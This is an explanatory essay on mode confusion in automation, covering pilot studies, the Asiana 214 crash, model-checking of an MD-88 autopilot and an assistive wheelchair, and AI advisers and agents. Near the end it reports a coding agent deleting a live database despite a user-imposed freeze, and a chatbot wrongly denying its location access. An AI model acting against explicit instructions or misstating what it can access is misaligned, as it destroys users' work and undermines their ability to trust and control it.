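Rosenkrans reports two findings that fit this explanation. Boeing researchers found that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of mode changes on the main flight display, even though a green box briefly highlights each one. Some of these misses are presumably harmless, since a pilot who expects a change may not need to see it. The second finding, which is harder to dismiss, comes from a 1995 simulator experiment. Researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, and although the display showed the normal indications, 11 of 12 pilots deviated significantly from the intended flight path.

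He also quotes a 737 captain whose aircraft hit another aircraft's wake during a turn. The system left the mode that was steering to the assigned heading, neither pilot noticed, and they were about 70 degrees off course before air traffic control corrected them.

### What pilots did not know about their own automation

Sarter and Woods began by sending a survey to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. An earlier survey by Earl Wiener had found that about 55 percent of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year's experience on the aircraft were still sometimes surprised by its automation, and that about 20 percent said there were modes or features they did not understand. The 737 pilots' ratings were broadly similar.

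The survey also asked for actual incidents. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded. Another 38 concerned the logic of the mode that controls climbs and descents along the programmed route. In one of these, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not correct the cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level past the point where its descent should have begun, slowing from 280 to 190 knots. When the crew started the descent themselves, the computer made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path.

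Only about 15 percent of the pilots surveyed replied, and those with an incident to report were probably more likely to do so, so the survey cannot show how common such incidents are. Sarter and Woods used it to find out what kinds of problem occur. They also watched ten crews training to fly the 737-300. The crews learned the basic procedures quickly, but in the last sessions many pilots still had gaps in their understanding of how the system worked as a whole. Some could describe what the autothrottle does in a normal take-off but could not apply this knowledge to an aborted one.

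The third study tested pilots on these problems directly. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, while the other six were finishing their training. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer introduced failures, recorded what the pilots did, and asked them questions in quiet moments.

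Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine work such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. On seven other tasks, more than 14 of the 20 showed gaps. The results included these:

| Task or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Abort the take-off at 40 knots | 16 of 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Name the mode indications to expect during take-off | 5 of 20 named both of the important ones |
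| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 knew the altitude |
| Get out of the automatic approach mode once it is following the runway's radio beams | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |
| Explain what happens if the beam that guides the descent fails | 54 percent knew the effect at about 3,000 feet, 15 percent the effect below 1,500 feet |

Aborting a take-off below 64 knots is dangerous if the pilot does not disconnect the autothrottle first. The autothrottle drives the throttles towards take-off power, and if the pilot pulls them back by hand, they move forward again. Most of the 20 pilots said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the engines and brake. Four mentioned disconnecting the autothrottle, but one of them thought of it only as standard procedure and did not know its purpose. Sarter and Woods concluded that 13 pilots did not understand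 how the autothrottle behaves during take-off, and that three more understood it but failed to use what they knew. They call this failure "inert knowledge", meaning facts that someone can recite but does not use when they matter.

The pilots answered this question before the take-off run and did not have to stop an aircraft. Two of them suggested that a pilot actually doing so might feel the throttles push forward and hold them back. In flight, eight of the 20 pilots, including five of the experienced ones, switched on the approach mode without first lowering the selected altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Seven pilots at some point entered a new target and forgot to activate a mode that would fly to it. They included five of the six trainees, so experience did help with this.

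Experience helped less with other gaps in pilots' knowledge. If the selected rate of climb is too steep, the system automatically switches to "level change" mode, which pilots had complained about in the survey. None of the six trainees could say that this would happen, and neither could five of the 14 experienced pilots.

Many pilots had not known about these gaps. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods found more problems in the simulator than the surveys had led them to expect, especially among experienced pilots, and cautiously interpreted this as a sign of overconfidence. Their caution was justified because the surveys collected general opinions, while the simulator study tested a different group of pilots on specially chosen difficult cases. Asking each pilot to predict success or failure before each task, as Sheridan had proposed, would have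 tested for overconfidence directly.

Their explanation of how such gaps persist is still plausible. Pilots rely on a few familiar methods, and when the keyboard unit becomes too complicated, they switch to the simpler control panel. The situations that would expose a gap are rare, so a pilot can fly for years without any evidence that part of their mental model is wrong.

### Why the display did not prevent the errors

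The cockpit contained all the information about the automation's state, but Sarter and Woods argue that pilots had to do too much work to use it. The mode abbreviations were in one place, the immediate targets were on the control panel, and the programmed targets were sometimes several pages deep in the keyboard unit. To learn what the aircraft would do next, a pilot had to find and combine these items, then interpret them using a mental model of how the modes interact, so the display was least useful to pilots whose models were wrong.

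Some indications were also easy to misread. In one type of aircraft, pilots enter vertical speed and descent angle through the same display, where a descent of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees. These are very different instructions, and the pilot has to check a separate indication to see which is active.

When the guidance beam for the descent failed in the simulator, the display showed the failure by removing symbols. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the instrument. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, but the observation fits their account of attention, since a missing symbol does not draw the eye.

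Weak feedback also has a slower effect, because a pilot who never sees clearly why the aircraft did something cannot correct the belief that made it surprising. Bainbridge had argued that operators learn about a process through use and feedback, and they appear to learn about the automation the same way. Better displays may therefore help people learn as well as help them in the moment.

### The autothrottle on Asiana flight 214

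On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by the South Korean airline Asiana hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and described the sequence of events in its summary, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*.

The aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change", which flies the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. The crew had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing and try again. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. In response, the autothrottle switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.

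Cox, the NTSB's operations investigator on the case, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing wanted pilots to be able to adjust the power briefly without disconnecting the autothrottle, so in HOLD mode the throttles stay where the pilot puts them. The 777's "wake-up" feature, which normally switches the autothrottle back on if the aircraft gets too slow, does not work in HOLD.

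The word HOLD appeared in green in front of each pilot, but none of the three in the cockpit noticed the change. The throttles stayed at idle, and the speed fell below the 137 knots the crew had selected. According to *Operational Factors*, the NTSB's slides for its board meeting, the second pilot called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots and added full power, but by then the aircraft could no longer climb away.

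The slides also report that the autothrottle would have returned to controlling speed if the crew had switched off both flight directors, which display steering guidance to the pilots. The crew switched off each one, but never had both off at the same time.

Investigators established this sequence of modes, speeds and switch positions, but the evidence for what the crew believed comes from their later statements. Cox writes that each of the three told investigators he had expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and maintain the selected speed. The crew had an interest in giving this explanation, but many other 777 pilots the investigators spoke to had the same misunderstanding. Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, and the simulator session on the wake-up feature did not show it.

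The NTSB's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), states that the pilot's "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic" led him to switch off automatic speed control by accident. The NTSB inferred this from his actions and his account of them, and the inference is well supported. Elsewhere the NTSB was more tentative, writing that the second pilot missed the selection of flight level change because his attention was "likely" on the flaps, and that fatigue "likely" made the crew perform worse.

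Two of the three sources of mode problems seem to have occurred together. The pilot did not know that the autothrottle was in HOLD or what HOLD would do. Even if he had read the display correctly, he might still have expected the wake-up feature to restore the speed. Cox adds that an instructor who had run into the exception himself had taught his students about it, including this pilot. The pilot may have forgotten the lesson, or it may have been inert knowledge of the kind Sarter and Woods describe.

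Mode confusion explains why the crew expected the speed to hold, but not why nobody checked it. The day was clear, the runway was in view, and lights beside it showed that the plane was too low. Cox counts 28 seconds from when the speed dropped below 137 knots to when the throttles moved forward, and he finds this the hardest part to understand. The NTSB attributes the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The airline's policy was to use as much automation as possible. The crew depended on a system to do something it was not doing, but this was not overreliance in the sense defined for decision aids, because nobody followed bad advice.

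### Is it just another name for operator error?

One objection is that "mode confusion" is only a more sympathetic name for operator error. The pilots of flight 214 were responsible for the aircraft's speed and did not watch it. Boeing took roughly this position. In submissions reported in AIN's *Asiana critical Boeing 777s autothrottle design* (2014), it blamed the pilots' actions and departures from procedure for the autothrottle not resuming control. Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed but, as KQED reports, argued that the aircraft should have been designed to maintain it. Both companies had a stake in where the blame fell. The NTSB named the crew's errors as the probable cause and listed the complexity of the automation and the inadequate descriptions of it as contributing factors, because they "increased the likelihood of mode error".

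The objection has some merit. An investigator who infers a false belief from a wrong action, and then uses that belief to explain the action, is reasoning in a circle. The diagnosis needs independent evidence, such as what the operator says when asked, or what other people in the same position believe.

The cockpit research does supply such evidence, because the errors clustered at particular points, whereas lapses by careless individuals alone would be scattered across tasks and people. In the aborted take-off, 16 of 20 pilots left out the same step, and 11 of 12 went off course when the mode changed without their command. Yet most of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator managed the routine tasks without difficulty. When most trained people fail at the same point, replacing one of them is unlikely to help. Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, made a similar point at the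 hearing on flight 214. In WGBH's *NTSB too much technology too little training caused Asiana crash* (2014), he says that designers trying to compensate for unreliable people had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types".

Andre and Degani's cruise control example supports the argument without relying on any driver's performance. Two of the system's states have identical switch positions but respond differently to the same foot movement, and anyone with the design on paper can see this before the car is built. Researchers later turned this kind of check into a formal search for mode confusion. The argument is a much weaker defence of the 28 seconds at San Francisco, because the speed was displayed throughout and its meaning did not depend on any mode.

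## Finding mode confusion by comparing state machines

Andre and Degani could find the trap in the cruise control by reading its design because it has only five combinations of machine and driver. An autopilot has many more, and in the late 1990s computer scientists began to automate the check. They describe the real system as a state machine, a set of states with rules for how each event moves the system between them. They write a second state machine for what a sensible operator would believe about the system. A program then runs every possible sequence of events through both and reports any sequence after which the two don't match.

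Computer scientists call this kind of exhaustive search model checking. Rushby (2002) explains it for psychologists in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* and compares it with simulator trials. A trial uses real pilots but covers only a small fraction of what could happen, while model checking covers everything with a very crude model of the pilot. Rushby writes that experience in hardware design suggests a complete search of a simplified description usually finds more problems than partial testing of the real system.

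### The MD-88 incident

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer of NASA reported it as one of five cases in which a crew strayed from the assigned altitude.

The autopilot's "pitch mode" determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs at a set rate, and in airspeed mode, it climbs at whatever rate keeps its speed constant. Neither mode stops the climb at a selected altitude unless the pilot also arms a separate function called capture. If capture is armed, the autopilot automatically switches near that altitude to a pitch mode called altitude capture, which levels the aircraft off smoothly, and then to altitude hold.

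The two functions have confusingly similar names, and entering altitude capture mode disarms capture. If the pilot then selects vertical speed or airspeed, the autopilot stops levelling off, and nothing is left to limit the climb.

The crew in the simulator had abandoned a landing and were level at 2,100 feet when air traffic control told them to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000, which armed altitude capture, and chose a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the airspeed button. Three seconds later the autopilot switched to altitude capture, and a tenth of a second later the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500.

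The captain's diagnosis was wrong. Capture had armed, but he had cancelled its effect by turning the wheel. A pilot who reached the same conclusion would check the arming more carefully next time, which would not prevent the same error.

### Two machines and a condition

Rushby leaves out speeds, climb rates and exact altitudes, because only mode changes matter here. He describes the autopilot with two variables: the pitch mode, which has four values, and whether capture is armed. A third variable, "ideal capture", represents what the pilot believes about capture.

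The pilot in this model believes that the pitch mode decides how the aircraft climbs and that capture decides whether the climb has a limit. Once armed, capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot switches it off. The rules are as follows:

- Vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold: the pilot selects that pitch mode.
- Capture button: capture switches from off to armed or from armed to off, and ideal capture switches with it.
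- Near (the aircraft approaches the selected altitude): if capture is armed, the pitch mode becomes altitude capture and capture disarms.
- Arrived (the aircraft reaches the selected altitude): if the pitch mode is altitude capture or capture is armed, the pitch mode becomes altitude hold and capture is off. Ideal capture also goes off.

"Near" has no effect on ideal capture, since this pilot ignores the altitude capture mode. Ignoring it is not a mistake in itself, because a mental model is useful partly because it leaves out details, and a pilot could reasonably treat altitude capture as just the autopilot's way of carrying out a capture. Rushby therefore requires only that ideal capture be on exactly when capture is armed or the pitch mode is altitude capture, not that the two descriptions be identical. This means the pilot should expect the aircraft to level off when it is going to, and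 at no other time.

Three events are enough to break this condition.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Ideal capture | Condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | Off | Yes |
| Pilot presses capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | On | Yes |
| Aircraft is near the altitude | Altitude capture | No | On | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | On | No |

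The search program, Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. The sequence is the same as in the simulator incident, but without the numbers.

An earlier paper by Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, shows the cause in a diagram. The pilot's mental model has one "capture active" state, which corresponds to two states in the autopilot. Selecting vertical speed keeps the limit in one of those states and removes it in the other.

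Rushby knew about the incident when he wrote the description, so finding it again is weak evidence that the method would have predicted it. The search's next result is more persuasive.

### Repairs that produced new surprises

Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already analysed the same case by hand, looking for design features known to cause trouble, such as mode changes the pilot did not command. They proposed keeping capture armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold. Rushby made this change and ran the search again.

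The modified autopilot stopped matching the pilot's mental model after two events. If the pilot arms capture and then presses altitude hold while climbing, the autopilot disarms capture, but the pilot believes it is still armed. A pilot who paused at 3,000 feet and then resumed the climb would have no altitude limit. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other goals, but they had not reported this problem.

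Rushby then let altitude hold suspend capture without cancelling it, so that capture would take effect again when the climb resumed. This time the search found a sequence in which the pilot arms capture, gets near the target altitude, and presses the capture button again to cancel. This turns capture off, but the pitch mode is still altitude capture, so the aircraft keeps levelling off.

For his last change, Rushby made the autopilot ignore the capture button during altitude capture. The search then found no errors in the seven reachable states. Four pitch modes with capture on or off would give eight combinations, but altitude capture can no longer occur with capture off.

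This success depends partly on a change to the simulated pilot. Under the new rule, the button press has no effect on either machine, so ideal capture also stays on. A real pilot who expected the button to work as usual would think capture was off while the aircraft kept levelling off, which is the surprise the change was meant to remove. The cockpit would need some sign that the press had done nothing. Rushby wrote that the best solution was not obvious and that he chose this one for simplicity.

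He also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can reverse ideal capture at any time. Many sequences then failed. The errors disappeared when he added a light that is on whenever capture is armed, had the pilot read it before every action, and required agreement only after the pilot's own actions.

The light works because the repaired autopilot keeps capture armed while it levels off. Rushby's rules also combine reading the light and acting on it in a single step, so nothing can change in between. In the simulator, the mode changed a tenth of a second before the captain moved the wheel. The display showed this change, and the word ALT disappeared, but a captain who had checked just before reaching for the wheel would have seen capture still armed.

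### A stricter definition of mode confusion

Rushby's condition requires the pilot's expectation and the autopilot's behaviour to match exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, argue that this is too strict. For example, someone who dials a number does not know whether the line will be free or busy, but is not surprised by either tone. They would be surprised if their own phone rang, or if there was no tone at all.

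Their definition starts from behaviour that can be seen from outside. A trace is a sequence of events that a system can go through. A failure, in their technical sense, is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse to perform after it. Let S be what the user expects, and P the machine's behaviour as it reaches the user through the senses. The user has no reason to be surprised if

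traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S)

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The machine then does nothing that the user has ruled out, and refuses nothing that the user is counting on. If either part is false, there is an automation surprise. Bredereke and Lankenau call it a mode confusion if it still occurs after they have reduced both descriptions to the aspects that matter for safety.

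This makes mode confusion broader than mistaking one mode for another. From the outside, two modes differ only in what the system may do next, so it would also count as mode confusion if a driver knew that the cruise control was active but wrongly expected it to brake for the car in front.

The test checks only whether the system behaves in a way that the user's mental model rules out, so a user who thinks that anything might happen can never fail it. A pilot who believed that the autopilot might or might not stop at 5,000 feet would not count as confused under this definition, and might well watch the altimeter more closely than the captain did. Bredereke and Lankenau accept that keeping many possibilities in mind is hard and can lead to mistakes, but they treat this as a separate problem from having a wrong mental model.

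They classify mode confusions by cause:

- Wrong knowledge: the user's mental model of the system or its surroundings is incorrect.
- Wrong simplification: the user knows how the system works but leaves out something that matters for safety.
- Wrong observation: the user cannot perceive an event, or perceives it without registering it.
- Wrong processing: the user's mental model is correct, but the user loses track of the current mode or applies a rule wrongly.

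The version in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) omits wrong processing. Adding it covers cases like Degani's on the motorway ramp, where he understood his cruise control but forgot that it was on.

Each cause calls for a different remedy. A complete manual helps with wrong knowledge, and one that marks the safety-relevant parts helps with wrong simplification. To prevent observation errors, Bredereke and Lankenau advise designers to check that the user can see and will notice every important event. To make processing easier, they recommend that the machine signal any choice it makes internally, so that the user doesn't have to track several possibilities.

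### The wheelchair that steers for itself

They applied the definition to Rolland, a powered wheelchair at the University of Bremen with distance sensors and a computer. The user steers with a joystick. If an obstacle is in the way, the computer slows the chair, steers it around the obstacle, and then returns it to its original direction. The computer starts doing this without a command, so the user may not notice that the mode has changed.

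The mental model came from Lankenau, who had driven the chair extensively. He had also seen its source code, though he and Bredereke say he did not think about the code while driving. They wrote down his expectations before extracting the machine's behaviour from the code, so that the code would not influence those expectations. To keep the search manageable, they replaced the range of speeds (−42 to 84 centimetres per second) with three values: standing still, slow and fast.

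Bredereke and Lankenau found one problem while writing down what the user can see, before they ran any search. On a curve, the back of the chair swings outwards and can come close to an obstacle behind the user's head. The chair then brakes or changes course for no reason the user can see.

The search found two problems that were new to Bredereke and Lankenau. Lankenau had wrongly believed that the steering returned to straight ahead whenever the chair stood still. The user can turn the wheels at a standstill, and may have to do so to get around a nearby obstacle, because the chair needs more room if it starts to steer only once it is moving. The other problem is that people feel a movement slightly after it begins, so a user can push the joystick forward and then to the right before feeling the effect of the first command. The two researchers considered this harmless at 6 kilometres per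 hour.

After they dealt with these problems, a search of about 100,000 states found no others. But their fixes mainly changed the description of the user. They corrected Lankenau's belief about the steering, added the blind spot to what the simulated user knows, and assumed that the senses were fast enough. They acknowledge that the proof holds only for this user and only while his mental model stays the same. A new owner who had never heard of the blind spot would still be surprised. For such people they suggest a display showing which part of the chair is about to hit something.

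The most useful result is that the search exposed an expert's false belief about the steering of his own machine. He had read the code, and the search found the error without anyone having to think of the right question.

### Whose mental model is it?

The comparison requires the operator's mental model to be written down, and the *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that extracting an accurate one from an operator is still difficult.

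Rushby replies that he is looking for error-prone designs, not psychological insight, so he only needs to show that a system violates a plausible expectation. Rushby and colleagues add that one pilot's mental model would reveal little about other pilots. They prefer a general model taken from training material, or from a simple requirement such as "this button should behave like a toggle".

This is a good answer when the search finds something. If a design contradicts a reasonable reading of its own manual, the designer should know about it even if it has not yet misled a pilot. For instance, an analyst who built a mental model of the 777's autothrottle from Boeing's manual might have made the same mistake as the crew of flight 214, and comparing that model with the real autothrottle would then have revealed the mistake.

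The result is less conclusive when the search finds no errors, because it applies only to the mental model that the analyst wrote down. A pilot with a different model may still be surprised. Rushby suggests using the method to find the simplest mental model that can accurately track the system, which partly avoids this problem. If even that model needs many states, the system is probably too complicated for people to operate reliably, whatever a particular pilot believes.

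The search also doesn't show how often a surprise will occur. It reports the sequence that surprised the captain and the one with the second press of the capture button in the same way, although only the first comes from an observed flight. Some sequences may even be physically impossible, because Rushby's rules deliberately allow the aircraft to arrive at an altitude before it gets near it. If a description that allows too many behaviours has no surprises, one that allows only some of those behaviours will have none either. The drawback is that an analyst may have to discard some false alarms.

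He also acknowledges that the method cannot detect problems that arise because an operator is overloaded or fails to recall the right mental model, and that he did not know whether his rules matched the real MD-88 autopilot. The example illustrates the technique but does not certify an aircraft.

### Why a learned model is harder to check

Rushby's method needs a description of the system's states and the rules that connect them. A neural network such as those in the cooling plants doesn't come with one. Its inputs include 50 measurements, and even if each could only be "high" or "low", there would be 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Programs that examine states one at a time routinely handle tens of millions, according to Rushby, and more indirect methods can often handle far more.

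Analysts normally group similar states together, so a large number of states would not by itself rule the method out. Bredereke and Lankenau could reduce the wheelchair's speeds to three values because they had its program and could work out which differences mattered. With a neural network, nobody knows in advance where the output changes. A group of inputs that look alike to an engineer may include a few that produce quite different outputs, and a search over the groups would miss them. Daily retraining would also make any completed search out of date.

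Analysts could build the missing description by experiment. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) describes a method that queries a black-box system and learns an interpretable model of what the system can do and with what probability. The number of possible queries grows exponentially, so the method has to choose among them. Analysts could then compare the learned description with a mental model, but they would have to confirm any disagreement on the system itself, because it might come from an error in the description. Because the description is probabilistic, they would also need something like Sheridan's measures of miscalibration in place of Rushby's yes-or-no condition.

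Automated planning research has a related idea called model reconciliation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) considers a robot whose plan is best according to its own model but not according to what a person believes about the robot. An explanation corrects the person's beliefs so that the plan is best under those beliefs too. Model reconciliation faces the same obstacle as Rushby's method. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) points out that the original approach often assumes the robot knows the person's mental model perfectly.

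Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, avoid this problem by waiting for the user to ask a question. If the user asks why their robot, a wheelchair-mounted arm, cannot pick up the "greenish cup", the question reveals that the user thinks the robot can see one. A language model then searches the robot's records to find out whether they include that kind of object, whether the robot has located one, and whether it can carry out the action. The user can also contradict the explanation, for example by saying that the microwave is open, and the system will overwrite the robot's record, which is an improvement only if the user is right.

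The robot's records in this system are still lists of named objects, actions and preconditions, so the language model interprets the question but does not replace the explicit description needed for a comparison. The process also starts only after something has surprised the user, whereas Rushby wanted to find potential surprises before anyone built the machine.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. The system uses a language model to generate possible kinds of mismatch between a person and a robot, and accepts one only after running explicit checks, some of them on state machines. A wrong guess therefore only wastes a check, provided the checks are sound. But a mismatch that the model never generates may go unchecked, and Rushby's exhaustive search was meant to avoid that kind of omission.

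Designers can also put explicit rules around the learned part and verify those rules. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies formal verification to the architecture of an aircraft system that adapts to its pilot's responses and preferences. If the pilot does not react to a warning about an unreliable sensor within five seconds, the system automatically switches to another sensor. A busy pilot could easily miss this change, but it follows a written rule, so an analyst could include it in a comparison like Rushby's. The preferences the system has learned from the pilot would still need a different kind of test.

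## Whether AI advisers and agents have modes

The written rules around a learned model can give an AI product modes even if the model itself has none. A product has modes if the same input could produce different responses depending on the system's own state.

It is harder to tell whether "mode confusion" explains an error better than "wrong expectation" does. A useful check is whether the user's expectation would have been right in another of the system's modes. If so, the user is wrong about which mode the system is in, and displaying the mode could help. If the expectation is wrong in every mode, the user has a false belief about the system that a mode display would not correct. This test is narrower than Bredereke and Lankenau's definition of mode confusion, which can include both kinds of error.

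### An image classifier

Suppose developers train a program to label chest scans as "normal" or "suspicious" and then freeze it. The program always gives the same scan the same label. It has an error boundary, because it is wrong about some scans, but it has only one mode.

A radiologist who trusts a scan-labelling program on blurred scans, where it often fails, has misjudged its error boundary. The blur is a property of the scan and not a mode of the program, which handles blurred scans by the same procedure as any other. Of the three sources of mode problems, the closest to this case is not knowing how a mode behaves, but when a program has only one mode, that just means having a wrong expectation of the program. The radiologist sees a label and perhaps a confidence score, and a mode indicator beside them would never change because there is only one mode to show.

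An adjustable threshold could cause mode confusion. Suppose one hospital sets the program to flag any faint shadow and another sets it to flag only clear ones. A radiologist who moves from the first to the second may find "normal" more reassuring than it should be, because she still interprets it in the way that was right at the first hospital. A line of text showing the threshold could prevent this mistake.

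### A chatbot with and without search

Many chatbots can either search the web or answer from what the model learned in training. If a company replaced its chief executive last week, the two methods may give different names for the chief executive. A service may also route each request to one of several models, such as a fast one for easy questions and a slower one for hard ones. These are modes in the strict sense, because the same question gets a different response depending on the state of the service.

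A search button that the user presses shows whether search is on. When the service sets the mode automatically, the user may have only indirect signs, such as links under the answer or a longer wait. The user can then misidentify the mode by assuming that the chatbot looked something up when it did not. The user may also be unable to predict the next change, because the screen does not show the rule for choosing a model.

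"Mode confusion" is a useful diagnosis here. Someone who trusts the chatbot on recent news because it searches the web may be right about that mode but not know whether it produced the answer in front of them. Teaching them more about chatbots in general would not help them find out.

People may not be able to tell from the wording of the answer either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents. In 224 of them, people could not tell where information came from, for instance whether the system had retrieved it or made it up. ChatGPT produced entire articles, with bylines, that the Guardian had never published. The category covers more than search, so the number does not measure how often people confuse the two modes.

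Users cannot safely check a chatbot's state by asking it. Wang and colleagues describe how Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so different answers to the same question do not prove that the mode has changed.

### An adviser that changes without notice

A user's model of an aid can also become false when the developer updates the aid. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea of backward compatibility in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust her program on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is more accurate overall but makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it for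 those patients.

To test the effect of such updates, the researchers had online workers play a game with an AI partner called Marvin. Marvin labelled objects as defective or not, and the player either accepted the label or took a perfect answer and earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The true answers were random, so players could not learn to do the task themselves. They could learn only which objects Marvin mislabelled, such as blue squares.

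Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first, so a player who accepted all its advice would earn nothing on average (80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0). An update after 75 of the 150 rounds raised its accuracy to 85 percent. For one group the update was compatible, meaning that it removed some errors and added none. Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares, for example. For another group the update moved the errors to objects that Marvin had previously labelled correctly.

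The compatible update improved the players' results. The incompatible update made Marvin more accurate but left players worse off than if Marvin had not changed, because they had to learn a new error boundary.

The payments show how this can happen. Over 100 objects, a player who knows the original boundary accepts the 80 correct labels and earns $3.20. In the worst case, all 15 of the new Marvin's errors fall among those 80 objects. A player who doesn't notice then earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. The size of the loss depends on the penalty, which the researchers set high to imitate high-stakes work.

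They also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second versions all performed better overall, but they correctly predicted only 40 to 76 percent of the cases that the first versions had predicted correctly. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these figures may overstate the usual disruption. Penalising new errors during training made the updates more compatible and reduced performance only slightly until the developers required high compatibility.

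Later research looked at how people react when a system changes. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that users often kept their trust in a system after an update had made it worse. The same review says Pareek and colleagues found that merely announcing an update can help repair trust after failures. Trust can also shift without good reason. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) notes that it can change when an update alters a system's explanations but not its decisions.

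*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) measured trust by how much people bet on an AI system's answers. The researchers inserted between one and nine confidently wrong answers. People then bet less, although beyond a certain number further errors made little difference. About 25 questions later, participants were getting better again at judging when the system was right, but they still bet less than they should have, which lowered the joint result. People can therefore relearn an error boundary, but their willingness to rely on the system recovers more slowly. Zhang, by contrast, found that trust persisted, perhaps because a modest loss of accuracy is harder to notice than a run of confident errors.

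An update is a mode change only in a loose sense. The same patient record now gets a different answer, but the doctor cannot switch back to the old version. She has mistaken the new version for the old one, much as a pilot mistakes one mode for another. A "version 2" label would alert her to the change, but it would help her less than an indicator light helps a driver, because she has never learned how version 2 behaves. The comparison with modes does explain why a year's experience makes her mistake more likely. To avoid it, she has to learn a new error boundary, or the developer has to preserve the old one.

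### Agents that plan, ask or act

AI agents resemble cockpit automation most closely, because many have settings that determine who acts. An agent asked to clean up a folder might write a plan, ask permission to delete each file, or delete the files without asking. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 agent systems and finds several such controls. Some let users write their own rules for when the agent must seek approval, and the coding tool Cursor has an "auto-run" setting in which the agent approves its own actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Anthropic's account of an "auto mode" in its coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic calls this mode "a safer way to skip permissions".

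Some of these modes begin without a command from the user. Operator, a browsing agent from OpenAI, enters a watch mode when it reaches a sensitive site, such as a bank or an email account. It then stops taking its regular screenshots, and the user must supervise it directly. A user who has looked away may not know that the agent now needs supervision. The 737 similarly switched to "level change" mode without a command from the pilots.

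All three sources of mode problems can occur with agents. A user may think the agent will ask first even though auto-run is on. Another may know that the agent needs approval for some commands but not which ones. A third may not expect the agent to change modes when it opens a new page.

Many agents display their plans and actions step by step, and people rely heavily on these displays. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, reports that practitioners often understand agents mainly through what they can see. How closely they monitor an agent depends on the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, time and fatigue. A list of completed actions may not show whether the agent will ask before taking the next one.

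Sometimes a user believes an agent is in a mode that does not exist. In July 2025 a company founder put Replit's coding agent under a "freeze", repeatedly telling it not to change anything, and it deleted the company's live database. He expected it to behave as if it were in a read-only mode, but the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent could still write to the database. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent weighs a prohibition typed into a prompt against its other instructions, so the prohibition does not block the action.

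Strictly speaking, this was a wrong expectation rather than mode confusion, because the instruction had not changed the agent's mode. The error has no equivalent in cockpits, where a pilot cannot create a mode by describing it. The concept of mode confusion still suggests a remedy, which is to make the freeze a real state that blocks changes.

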